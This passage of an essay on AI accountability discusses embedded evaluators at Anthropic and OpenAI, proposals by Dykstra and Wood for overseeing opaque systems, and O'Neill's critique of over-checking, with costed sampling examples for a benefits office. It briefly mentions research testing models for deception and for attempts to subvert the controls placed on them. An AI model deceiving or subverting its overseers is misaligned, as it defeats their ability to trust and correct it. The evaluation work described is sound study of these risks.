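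METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a review published in May, METR accepted the company's conclusion about the risk from automated research, but only because of later evidence. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's own report, it would probably have disagreed. Gyges's objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

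OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organizations, including METR. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they can publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable if a report would show attackers how to exploit a flaw, but harder to justify if the flaw is already harming users who could protect themselves if they knew about it.

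The access is also narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both the promise and researchers who think the programme falls far short of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

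One of the four, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It could find faults in those tests during the review, but not faults that appear after it leaves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it could not examine.

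These arrangements provide evidence and a partly independent check that could reveal some failures. They do much less for accountability. Someone harmed by a model can't use them to contest anything, and the main consequence of an unfavorable report is embarrassment for the company. That may matter a great deal to a company that sells itself as safe, but the company decides whether to invite the evaluators back.

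### Two proposals for using systems that nobody fully understands

In *Accountable partial understanding*, security researcher Dykstra (2026) starts from the fact that no one person or organization fully understands a large software system. He worries that attackers exploit the gap between what a system does and what the people in charge know about it. He proposes that organizations state what they understand and what they assume, support this with evidence that others can inspect, make someone responsible, record what remains unknown, give each person information they can act on, and keep all this up to date.

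The record of unknowns would be a useful addition to the six conditions. The benefits office might write down that nobody has tested the scores of claimants whose banks moved their accounts, name someone to deal with the problem, and set a date after which it must stop using those scores. A manager who signed that entry could hardly say later that nobody had thought of the problem.

Dykstra also suggests measuring how long an organization takes to notice that its old evidence no longer applies. For example, an auditor could delete the addresses from copies of a few hundred records, run them through a test version of the scoring system, and count the days until someone reports the problem. This would test the organization's checks before a real fault harms anyone.

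His account of independence is stricter than it first appears. An AI agent that repairs a program and then writes the tests for the repair is checking its own work. Having a second model check the repair helps little if both models use the same instructions, tools and data, because they may make the same mistake.

Dykstra notes that an employer can sanction a colleague who approves something carelessly, whereas nobody is responsible for a software agent's approval unless people arrange for someone to be. Yet his requirements don't include consequences for anyone, so an office that bears only £200 of a £5,000 loss could keep excellent records and still stop paying for £15 checks. Dykstra also admits that nobody yet knows how to measure whether an organization has achieved accountable partial understanding. Until someone does, managers could fill in the records as a formality.

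Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, puts more weight on the person who works with the system. He compares opaque military AI to a combat dog. A dog's handler can't see into its mind, but she has trained with it, knows what upsets it and answers for what it does when she lets it off the leash. Wood wants soldiers to become "handlers" of AI systems. They would take part in training, try to trick the system into mistakes, and help decide how to retrain it after a failure. They could also refuse to use the system.

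This gives responsibility to someone who can prepare for it, unlike a caseworker who first sees the software on the day she has to approve its decisions. But a handler can still become a moral crumple zone. Even if she has trained the system carefully, it may have a fault that no exercise would have revealed, or a commander may punish her for refusing to use it.

Wood also relies on the handler's "gut feelings" as a check when there is no time for anything else. He argues that familiarity matters more than technical knowledge, since pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would. Yet he concedes in a note that owners are not always better at predicting what their pets will do. If familiarity increases trust more than it improves prediction, that trust is poorly calibrated.

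A handler learns immediately when her dog bites the wrong person, but a caseworker gets no such feedback from a fraud score, so she could use the software for years and become confident without getting better at spotting its mistakes. Wood also recognizes that, unlike a dog, one AI system may control many machines and repeat an error across all of them. An update could also change how a familiar system behaves overnight. An organization could test a handler's intuition about an AI system by recording when she expects it to fail and comparing her predictions with what happens. If she does no better than chance, her intuition is not a check on the system.

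*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes when human judgement can help. Suppose software flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard watching the video can see that he has no weapon and decide not to act. If the same software controls a weapon beyond radio range, nobody can stop it. The guard catches the error because she has video to check the flag against and time to watch it; good character alone would not have revealed it.

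### When demands for accountability damage trust

More checking can also make an institution work worse. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that Britain's attempts to make professionals more accountable were damaging the trust they were supposed to restore. She compared this constant checking to pulling up plants to see how their roots are growing. Doctors, teachers and police officers had to meet targets and record their work in ever more detail. This took time from patients, pupils and victims, and officials often chose targets because they were easy to measure.

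Her objection applies to the benefits office. If a manager counts how many files each caseworker opens, caseworkers will open files without reading them. If the manager punishes every mistake, caseworkers will stop reporting mistakes. Each measure looks like accountability but makes it harder to find out how well the system works.

O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, but have professionals explain their work to people with enough time and experience to judge it. She thought the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. Cranefield and Oren cite more optimistic research by Greiling, which suggests that accountability can increase trust by showing that an organization is competent, and that controls help when they are impersonal and follow rules.

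Random sampling is a control of that kind. The office can mix test cases into the scoring system's work every day without demoralizing caseworkers or implying that they are dishonest. The harm O'Neill describes arises when the office monitors staff instead, so it should examine the software's results first and protect staff who report their own mistakes, as in the aviation example.

Sampling also keeps the cost down. If the software improved until only one suspension in 1,000 was wrong, each £15 check would prevent only £4 of harm on average, and the office would be right not to check every suspension. It should still check some, because the formula includes only the mistakes that checks catch directly, and checks can also reveal signs of mistakes in other suspensions.

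Suppose the office makes 10,000 suspensions a year and a faulty update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 3%. The update would cause 290 more wrongful suspensions and £1.45 million of harm a year. Checking a sample of 300 files would cost £4,500. Even if the checkers recognized only 80% of the mistakes, they would expect to find about seven, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000.
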